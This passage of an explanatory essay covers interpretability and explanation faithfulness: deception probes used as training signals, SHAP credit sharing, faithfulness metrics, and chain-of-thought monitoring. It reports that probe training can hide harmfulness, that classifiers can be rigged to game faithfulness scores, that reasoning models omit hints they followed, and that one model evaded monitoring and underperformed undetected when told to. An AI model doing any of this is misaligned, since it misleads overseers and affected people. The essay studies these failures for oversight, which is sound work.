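Suppose a safety reviewer uses a probe for deception to decide which models to approve. She has 100 honest models and 100 deceptive ones. The probe passes 95 of the honest models and 10 of the deceptive ones, so a model that passes has about a 90 per cent chance of being honest (95 out of 105).

Suppose the developers had trained all 200 models to get good readings from that probe. Training made 40 of the deceptive models honest, but it also changed the readings of most of those that stayed deceptive. All 140 honest models now pass, and so do 50 of the 60 deceptive ones, so a model that passes has only a 74 per cent chance of being honest (140 out of 190). Although more of the models are honest than before training, the reviewer is worse at telling which ones to trust.

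Training on the measure makes it less informative, even if no one cheats. Before such training, a good reading was probably due to the model having the good trait. Afterward, the training may instead have improved the reading without changing the trait. Faithfulness scores for explanations can become less informative in the same way if developers tune their explanations to raise the scores.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that used probes as the only signal of good behaviour, plus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. One set of experiments started with models that complied with harmful requests. When the probes stayed fixed throughout training, their readings became as good as the training objective could make them, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. An overseer who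 saw only the readings would have concluded that the training had worked perfectly.

The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probes to match the changing model. Harmful compliance fell, but a probe can penalise a harmful answer without specifying a good one, and the models rarely refused outright. Some of their replies were garbled, and one model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

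Honesty improved without such oddities. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and tested it on 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on probe design, while its general abilities held steady.

Critics of such training want to reserve interpretability tools for checking finished models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on these tools "the most forbidden technique". If developers train on every tool that can detect deception, overseers will have no independent way to look for it. Defenders reply that all training relies on imperfect measures, including measures of behaviour, and that overseers can still check for deception with a separate measure kept out of training.

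Suppose the safety reviewer has a second probe that was not used in training and still passes 95 per cent of honest models and 10 per cent of deceptive ones. It would pass 133 of the 140 honest models and 6 of the 60 deceptive ones, so a model that passed would have a 96 per cent chance of being honest. That chance is higher than before training because more models are now honest.

This only works if training on the first probe leaves the second one accurate. The probe experiments give some support for that assumption, because training improved behaviour and left the traits about as easy to detect as before. After training, the researchers fitted new probes from scratch. Given one honest and one dishonest answer, these probes ranked them correctly 98 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the original model. For harmfulness, the figures were 85 to 90 per cent, compared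 with 88 and 89 for the two original models.

These tests used answers whose honesty the researchers already knew. They show that a new probe can still separate honest answers from dishonest ones, which is somewhat easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model is deceptive. The models were fairly small, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold under stronger training.

A separate measure can lose its value even if it isn't part of the training objective, because developers who check it after each run and keep the best-scoring version are selecting for the score. The honesty experiments have a mild form of this problem, because the researchers chose which version of each model to analyse further by its score on the same 100 test prompts. That could inflate the result a little, but chance error on 100 prompts is around five points, far too small to explain a rise of up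 to 28. Prasad and colleagues have a different problem with independence, because Gemini supplied the labels for their probes and also judged the final model. A consistent error by Gemini could affect both, so they checked many of its judgements by hand.

An overseer therefore needs to know how a measure has been used as well as its latest reading. A negative result from a deception probe is strong evidence if nobody trained on the probe or used it to choose between versions. The same result is much weaker evidence when the probe supplied the reward, even if the training succeeded.

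### True to the model or true to the data

A developer improving a model cares about the inputs the model uses, but a scientist may also care about the unused ones. When two inputs are correlated, a model can often predict well from one of them, and a scientist may learn very little about the world from knowing which one it uses.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that this affects the way SHAP divides credit. SHAP considers what the model's average output would be if only some inputs were known, then works out how much the average changes as each further input becomes known. It repeats this for every order in which the inputs could become known and averages the changes. The result depends on how the software fills in the inputs that are still unknown. For a model *f* and a set *S* of known inputs, there are two options:

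- E[*f*(*x*) | do(*S*)], which fills in the unknown inputs from the whole population, ignoring any correlation with the known ones. The resulting shares are true to the model.
- E[*f*(*x*) | *S*], which fills them in from people who match the known inputs. The resulting shares are true to the data.

The toy lender's formula gives two points for every €1,000 of monthly income. Suppose the reference is its average applicant, who earns €4,000. The refused applicant earns €3,000, which lowers her score by two points relative to the reference. The lender also records rent, which the formula ignores, but people who pay as little rent as she does earn €3,200 on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that loans and years at an address are unrelated to income or rent.

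In the shares that are true to the model, rent gets zero because changing it never changes the score. For the shares that are true to the data, the change credited to each feature depends on which becomes known first. If her rent becomes known first, her expected score drops by 1.6 points, since 2 × (3.2 − 4) = −1.6, and learning her income then lowers it by the remaining 0.4. If her income becomes known first, her expected score drops by the full two points, and learning her rent then changes nothing. The shares in the last column are the averages over the two orders.

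| Input | True to the model | True to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | −1.2 |
| Rent | 0 | −0.8 |

Both columns add up to −2, so the adding-up kind of completeness doesn't distinguish them. If the lender sent the applicant the second column, she might move to a more expensive flat to raise her score, but the score would not change. A researcher studying loan applicants' finances would learn more from the second column, because rent carries information about income.

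Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health records for 25,535 people. They trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so it received no credit in the shares that were true to the model. It did receive credit in the shares that were true to the data, because it is correlated with inputs that the model used.

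Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on one task about a model and one about the world. The first task used records from the lending site LendingClub and a model that predicted which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by their shares and replaced them one at a time with the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the inputs by the shares that were true to the model.

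This test strongly favours the version that won. In a linear model, an input's true-to-the-model share is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets the input to its average. The test confirms that these shares describe the formula, but not that an applicant could act on them. She can't set her age to the average, and taking a second job might change several inputs at once.

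*True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends being true to the model for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting in which people use it, which doesn't help in judging its effects on real populations. The objection has some force for overseers, because a lender can leave ethnicity out of a model and still use inputs correlated with it. Shares true to the model would give ethnicity a zero, while shares true to the data could reveal the connection. Chen and colleagues also make this point, and add that simpler checks for correlation could find the connection too. But the objection doesn't help the refused applicant, who needs to know which inputs affect the formula's output.

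Their second task used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They invented a drug response for each patient, which was the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus some noise. Because they knew which genes went into the response, they could count how many of them each explanation found.

The researchers first trained a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by shares that were true to the data identified more of the 40 genes than ranking them by shares that were true to the model, at every point in the ranking. When shares were true to the data, a gene the model had ignored could still receive credit through its correlation with a gene the model used. This would be a serious fault in an explanation of the model, but it gives biologists a better list of genes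 to test.

Chen and colleagues also got a better list by changing the model. They trained a version that spreads its weights across correlated genes, and shares that were true to this model worked about as well as shares that were true to the data. Training the model took seconds, while calculating the shares that were true to the data took six hours. Researchers seeking discoveries can replace a model with one that is easier to learn from, but an overseer has to judge the model that made the decision.

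### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program had learned

In the gene experiment, the researchers knew what there was to find. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, by contrast, might have learned ideas that no human had a name for, since it had learned by playing against itself and had become stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such ideas and teach them to grandmasters. PNAS published the work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

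AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared its activations along the continuations it preferred with those along worse ones, and treated each direction that consistently separated the two as a candidate concept.

The researchers then used two filters to remove candidates that were unlikely to be worth a grandmaster's time. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild a direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

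In the human test, four grandmasters first solved chess puzzles without help, then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four players improved, from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44, an average gain of about 22 points. The smallest gain equals one extra correct answer in 16. With only four players, each compared only with their own earlier score, some of the improvement could come from chance, practice or easier puzzles in the last phase. It is encouraging that all four improved, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

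The grandmasters learned the concept from example positions, without having it described in words. A handful of positions is an extremely incomplete account of AlphaZero's play, and most people would learn nothing from it. It suited grandmasters because they are unusually good at seeing what several positions have in common.

The scoring measures how well the players learned to choose AlphaZero's moves. Those moves are probably good, since AlphaZero is the stronger player, but the experiment did not measure whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. Measuring that would test the concept outside the model, and it would be fairly easy to do in chess.

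### Checking a discovery outside the model

Medicine is a harder case because a model can predict well for reasons unrelated to the disease. Shen, whose case against relying on interpretability appeared earlier under debugging, extends it to science. He says that if a model has learned shortcuts, interpreting it produces shortcuts that look like insights. He prefers the traditional method, in which scientists write rival hypotheses as models and compare how well each fits the data.

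The hospital model that linked asthma with survival from pneumonia supports his warning, but his alternative might not have done better. If the records don't show which patients received early treatment, a model built on the hypothesis that asthma is protective could fit the records very well. Comparing hypotheses also requires someone to have thought of the right one. Explanations can suggest hypotheses that nobody had considered, which is how the AlphaZero researchers were trying to use them.

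The two approaches are compatible if scientists treat the explanation as a source of hypotheses and test them with evidence from outside the model. In the leukaemia experiment, Chen and colleagues could check the ranking against the 40 genes they had chosen. Biologists studying a real drug have no such list, so they would have to alter the activity of a highly ranked gene in cancer cells and see whether the cells' response to the drug changed. If it did, the finding would hold even if the model had never used that gene.

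## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

To test a claim about what determined a model's output, researchers have to alter the input or the model itself and check whether the result fits the explanation. Different tests often favour different explanations of the same output, so whoever picks the test partly decides which explanations count as faithful.

### Removing the named factors or keeping only those

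Many tests use the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability it gives to a refusal. Write *s*(*x*) for the score on the original input *x*, and *R* for the factors that the explanation names. Two widely used measures are:

- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)
- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the factors the explanation names, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only those factors, so a lower value is better, though some papers reverse the sign.

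Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a short, favourable film review that a model classes as positive with 70 per cent confidence. Removing the words the explanation highlights lowers confidence to 40 per cent, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 65 per cent, sufficiency would be 0.05, meaning that the model kept nearly all its confidence.

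Removing a factor is harder than it sounds. A lender's model requires a number for income, so the tester has to use one from a reference applicant. She can delete words from a text, but the model may never have seen such fragments in training, so its score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the deleted words mattered.

### Resetting the model

Another test leaves the input alone and replaces the model's weights, the numerical settings it acquired in training, with random numbers. The damaged model in the planted-fault experiments came from the same procedure. For a heat-map method *E*, the tester can then calculate

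similarity = rank correlation between *E*(*x*, trained weights) and *E*(*x*, random weights)

Rank correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Similarity should be low, because the reset model has lost everything it learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on popular heat-map methods, resetting image classifiers layer by layer from the top. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Two methods failed because they produced almost the same maps however much of the network the team reset. These were Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps resembled the output of an edge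 detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Anyone who saw a crisp outline of a bird could easily have believed that the model had recognised the bird.

With another method, integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird was still visible in the maps after several resets, and the correlation stayed high if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the output. When they took that into account, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers.

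The team also trained models on shuffled labels. These models memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the model had learned what the digit looked like.

These tests are good at ruling methods out, but passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass.

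### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a missed payment or an unverified address, and an applicant has both. The score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The tester removes a factor by substituting a clean payment record or a verified address.

| What the explanation names | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
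| Missed payment | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Unverified address | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Income, which the model ignores | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

"You missed a payment" is a perfect explanation when judged by sufficiency, but no better than naming her income when judged by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. The missed payment was enough for a refusal, but removing it would have changed nothing because the address was also enough.

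An engineer checking that the missed-payment rule works would be satisfied with the one-factor explanation, but an applicant who paid her arrears because of it would be refused again. A tester who removed factors one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, while SHAP, with a clean record as its reference, would attribute half of the refusal to each.

### Eight criteria for one requirement

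*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that conflicts like this are inherent in the measures. It examines eight criteria for explanations that either give each input a share of the credit or name the important inputs.

| Criterion | What a faithful explanation should achieve |
|---|---|
| Infidelity | Its shares predict how much each alteration changes the score |
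| Faithfulness correlation | The shares of a group of inputs rise and fall with the effect of replacing that group |
| Comprehensiveness | Removing the named factors lowers the score |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Altering inputs from the top of its ranking downwards lowers the score quickly |
| Prediction gap on important features | Disturbing its top-ranked inputs moves the score a lot, up or down |
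| Sufficiency | The named factors alone keep the score high |
| Insertion | Restoring a blurred image from the top of its ranking downwards raises the score quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturbing all the other inputs hardly moves the score |

All eight fit one formula:

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ℓ(*ω*)]

Here *ω* is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, ℓ rates how the model's score responded to the alteration, and 𝒜 combines the ratings, usually by averaging them. The criteria differ in which alterations they use, which responses they rate highly, and how they combine the ratings.

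Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs and a score of 20 to prove that these choices can reverse a ranking. Removing each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compared three explanations on three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual changes in the score, and the other two criteria test each explanation's two top-ranked inputs.

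| Shares for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The top one exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but the model scores only 1 when given just the two inputs that explanation ranks highest. The example is artificial, so we can't tell from it how often the ranking of real explanations reverses between measures, but the model isn't strange, since adding an input never lowers its score.

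Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about measures of faithfulness mainly because the same explanation can have more than one meaning. "The missed payment mattered", for example, could mean that the payment was enough for refusal or that refusal depended on it. In their view, rival ideas of faithfulness are not the main reason, because everyone wants an accurate account of the model's behaviour. Differences in the accuracy of instruments are not the main reason either, because a more precise instrument would not help to choose between the two meanings. That choice has to depend on what people use the explanation for.

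Their case for a shared idea of faithfulness is partly circular, because they included only criteria that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. Their formula doesn't cover the rival idea that an explanation must describe the model's internal computation, or tests that change the model, such as resetting the weights. But their argument about ambiguity doesn't depend on which criteria they included, as the example of the lender with two grounds for refusal shows.

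### Choosing a measure for a credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues then tried to settle the choices for one real use, the adverse action notice, in which a US lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. They examined a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related inputs into understandable factors, then uses a version of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this procedure selects the notice that scores highest on a form of faithfulness correlation, so the bank's researchers had in effect adopted that measure of faithfulness.

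The notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and help her see where she fell short. Both aims favour using someone who only just qualified as the reference, as one of the regulator's examples does. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses an applicant with a favourable value on every input, at the 75th percentile.

Knowing an explanation's purpose helps less when factors interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. SHAP splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. If the applicant had to lower her log-odds by 3.5 to qualify, correcting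 either one alone would not be enough. She could qualify by correcting her credit use, which would remove the whole joint effect of 4, but the notice gave her no reason to check that entry for errors.

The standard measures also disagree about this notice. It scores best on sufficiency because the two factors it names, late payments and enquiries, account for 5.5 points on their own, more than any other pair. But a notice naming late payments and credit use would score higher on comprehensiveness, because removing those two lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with only 5.5 for late payments and enquiries.

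Ranking factors by what correcting each one would achieve doesn't solve the problem for the applicant with the missed payment and the unverified address, because correcting either factor alone achieves nothing. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for penalties of that kind. They leave open how to treat interactions, and they don't choose among the eight criteria. An auditor can still use their analysis to ask a lender which reference it chose, how it divided joint effects, and why those choices suit the person reading the notice.

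### Better scores for the same explanations

A lender that knows which measure the auditor will use could also design its model to score well. Hsia and colleagues showed that this is easy to do with text classifiers. Testers create texts that contain only the highlighted words, or everything except those words, and the method exploits the difference between these texts and ordinary documents.

They trained a detector to tell which kind of text had arrived and wrapped it around the original classifier. The wrapped model treats each kind differently:

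- For an ordinary document, it passes on the original classifier's answer.
- For highlighted words alone, it reports full confidence in the original prediction.
- For a document without its highlighted words, it reports zero confidence in that prediction.

On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention, which many language models compute to weigh words against one another. The explanations themselves and the accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME had scored without manipulation.

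EVAL-X, a measure designed to resist some kinds of cheating, uses a separate model, trained on partly hidden texts, to predict the label from the highlighted words alone. An explanation could score well by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one, which would let the model predict the label without giving a human reader any useful information. Hsia and colleagues found two simple codes of this sort that achieved optimal scores.

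A company that wants approval has a reason to use this trick, unlike an engineer debugging a model, and an auditor who receives only the scores could not detect it. If the auditor had access to the model, she could check its confidence on fragments, where repeated values of exactly 0 or 1 would be suspicious.

### Whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer

Many researchers accept a language model's chain of thought as an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

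The best-known test of these accounts comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. The hint may be an expert's opinion, a claim about what the model answered earlier, or an answer key that seems to have leaked. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning admits using the hint:

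acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint ÷ all switched answers

The original test also corrects for switches that would have happened by chance. In that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These models acknowledged using improperly obtained answer keys in 79.4 per cent of cases, but acknowledged copying their supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent.

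DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young had made the hints more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. Another part comes from the judge, the language model that reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. His companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 switched answers and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate varied by 30.6 percentage points depending on the method.

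In the most recent large replication, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirty models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written that its newer models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test useless, but Redwood found that they still did. All thirty models mentioned the wrong hints they followed more often than the right ones, by a median of 34 points. GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left the hints out.

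Redwood Research could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1 with a modern judge. When it used Claude 3 Opus, a judge from closer to the time of the original study, it got an acknowledgement rate close to the published one. One transcript on which the two judges disagreed concerns a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. The prompt included what looked like leaked grading code, which marked option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian, as the correct answer.

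In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly argued for C, respecting her refusal, but kept returning to the code. It then answered B and justified this by citing her isolation and the hospital's possible liability. The newer judge counted the hint as acknowledged because DeepSeek-R1 discussed the code in its reasoning and gave the answer that matched it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed because DeepSeek-R1 had argued against relying on the code. Both readings are defensible, but someone who saw only the final answer would have read a respectable justification that didn't mention the code.

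Such gaps seem to be common. Using a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers, which are usually all that patients and borrowers see.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't report everything that influenced a large network, and it may be accurate about the steps it does report. In some models, other measures judged more than half of the flagged texts to be faithful. One alternative, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses, asks whether reading the text helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions:

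gain = (accuracy with the text − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions improve from 60 to 80 per cent correct, the gain is 0.5, or half the possible improvement. A text could score well on this measure and still omit the hint. The objection is a good reason not to call every such text false, but it wouldn't reassure the patient, because the text left out the one influence that changed the answer.

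### What a monitor needs from the reasoning

A safety team that only wants to notice when a model is planning something harmful may not need a faithful account of each answer. The experiments in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggest that reasoning texts might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the text to a scratchpad. A model that needs the scratchpad for a difficult task has to write down some of what it is doing.

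Researchers have since tested this idea with hints that a model can use only after a calculation too long to do without writing it out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) covers 11 models from six families and reports that the calculation generally appears in the text, where a monitor can see it. Simple influences, such as a professor's opinion, need no calculation, so this result gives little reason to expect that they would appear in the text too.

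Researchers score monitoring differently from faithfulness. A common measure, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, is

monitorability = share of real problems caught × share of harmless cases left alone

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of problems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues from two experiments that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee a high score on this measure, or the reverse. In one experiment, models looked for security flaws in computer code. For one model, blocking a direction in its activations linked to spotting a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while blocking random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written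 reasoning reflected the computation. Yet a jury of three language models, which had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, graded only 42 per cent of that model's analyses correctly, less than the 53 per cent it would have achieved by always answering "correct".

Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that blamed a memory overflow on hidden characters in the text, even though the functions involved all stop reading at the same character, so no overflow would occur. More faithful reasoning would not have fixed this, because the jury already had the information it needed to spot the mistake.

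In the other experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from a supposed authority, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change. A simple rule that used only the final answer identified them equally well, so we can't conclude much about the value of the reasoning text from the monitor's success.

Monitoring that works now may not keep working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. In most of these tests, the model had instructions to evade. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

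### How much unfaithfulness each purpose can tolerate

Engineers, developers and scientists can accept an explanation method that identifies the right cause nine times in ten, because they can check the result by experiment before anyone relies on it.

A monitor that misses individual cases can still catch a problem that recurs. If it has a 70 per cent chance of catching a certain kind of sabotage, and a model attempts it in five separate tasks, the chance of missing all five attempts is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, assuming the misses are independent. But if the model's reasoning always leaves out the same motive, the monitor may miss all five. And if one act is enough to do serious damage, the relevant risk is the 30 per cent chance of missing that act.

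If a lender sends 10,000 notices using a method that is right nine times in ten, 1,000 people get the wrong reason. The method's average accuracy doesn't help them, and they can't rerun the model to check whether their own reason is wrong. Naming one true cause isn't always enough either. An applicant rejected for both a missed payment and an unverified address needs to hear about both, because if she fixes only one, she will be rejected again.

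## Why one decision has many defensible explanations

Faithfulness is easy to check at the toy lender because anyone can recompute a score from the formula. But the formula alone doesn't settle why the lender refused the applicant who earns €3,000 a month, has two open loans and has lived at her address for a year. She scored 1 and needed 4. A feature attribution compares her with a reference applicant, so the explanation depends on which reference applicant is chosen.

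| Reference applicant | Score | Share for income | Share for loans | Share for address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 a month, three loans, three years | 4 | −4 | +3 | −2 |
| €3,000 a month, no loans, two years | 8 | 0 | −6 | −1 |

When she is compared with the first reference applicant, low income is the main reason for the refusal, and her loans count in her favour because she has one fewer. Her loans become the main reason when she is compared with the second, and income plays no part. Both rows are exact, since each share is the input's weight in the formula times the difference between the two applicants' values for that input, and the shares add up to the gaps of −3 and −7.

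Counterfactual explanations don't need a reference, but one decision can still have several of them. She would have scored 4 if she had earned €1,500 more a month, closed one loan, or stayed at her address for three more years. She would also have scored 4 with €1,000 more a month and one more year at her address. A lender could therefore truthfully attribute the decision to her income or to her loans.

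### Changing the method or the model

Real models allow a wider choice of explanations than a three-term formula does. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a model's prediction about one person. The model used 12 facts from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while a counterfactual method attributed the largest share to capital gains.

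The methods measure different things, so one could object that they don't really conflict. A gradient-based method, for example, would report the toy lender's weights of 2, −3 and 1 for every applicant, whatever the reference. Bordt and colleagues accept this and reply that it supports their point, because whoever provides the explanation chooses which of these things to measure.

Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On records of diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, agreed on 94 per cent of predictions. SHAP still explained their predictions differently for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same kind of classifier trained on random labels, just as some heat maps had stayed similar when labels were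 shuffled.

Using German credit records with 20 facts about each applicant, the team found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model (76 per cent accurate) also worked for another (74 per cent accurate). If a lender switched models while an applicant was following its advice to pay off a loan, the advice could easily stop working.

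These demonstrations are small, and several are based on a single person. The supplement shows the first six test cases for each comparison of attributions, so the team did not have to search hard for disagreement. But the experiments can't establish how common such disagreement is.

### How often explanations disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. Most compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation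 and against it in another.

The team turned these answers into measures. The simplest compares the *k* most important inputs in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both lists ÷ *k*

Stricter versions also require each input to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The researchers applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit records, perhaps because they have 20 inputs and the defendants' records have only seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top words in the same position.

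The simplest measure overstates how much the methods agree when a dataset has few inputs. For the defendant data, the researchers compared each method's top five inputs out of seven, so any two lists had to share at least three. Two lists drawn at random would score 0.71 on average. The methods do sometimes agree, however. When LIME and SHAP divided credit among whole regions of a photograph, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

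A second group of 25 people, about half of them from universities, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. A third of their reasons were about the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third were about which explanation better fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky in debugging because the most useful explanation may be one that nobody expected.

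Fourteen people in this group had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The study's headline figure, that 86 per cent choose arbitrarily or don't know how to choose, therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control while training a model. Training a model to reduce this disagreement would spare users some confusion, but when two methods then named the same input, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the input mattered most.

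Even a single method can produce a different explanation when developers retrain the same kind of model on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. When the model is trained 20 times, with only the random starting point changed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the other half.

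There is a proof that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) when equally good models can rely on different inputs. Suppose training sometimes produces a model that relies mainly on income and sometimes an equally good one that relies mainly on the debt-to-income ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking can't avoid this conflict by tying the two inputs, so one of the three properties must be given up.

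In their survey, 68 per cent of 77 public datasets showed this kind of instability. The theorem concerns an input's importance to the model as a whole, so this figure doesn't measure the proportion of refused applicants whose reasons would change. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the shares over at least 25 trained models. This makes reversals rare but produces ties between interchangeable inputs, which is an accurate result. However, the average describes all of those models, and usually only one of them was used to refuse the applicant.

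### What an exact share cannot tell an applicant

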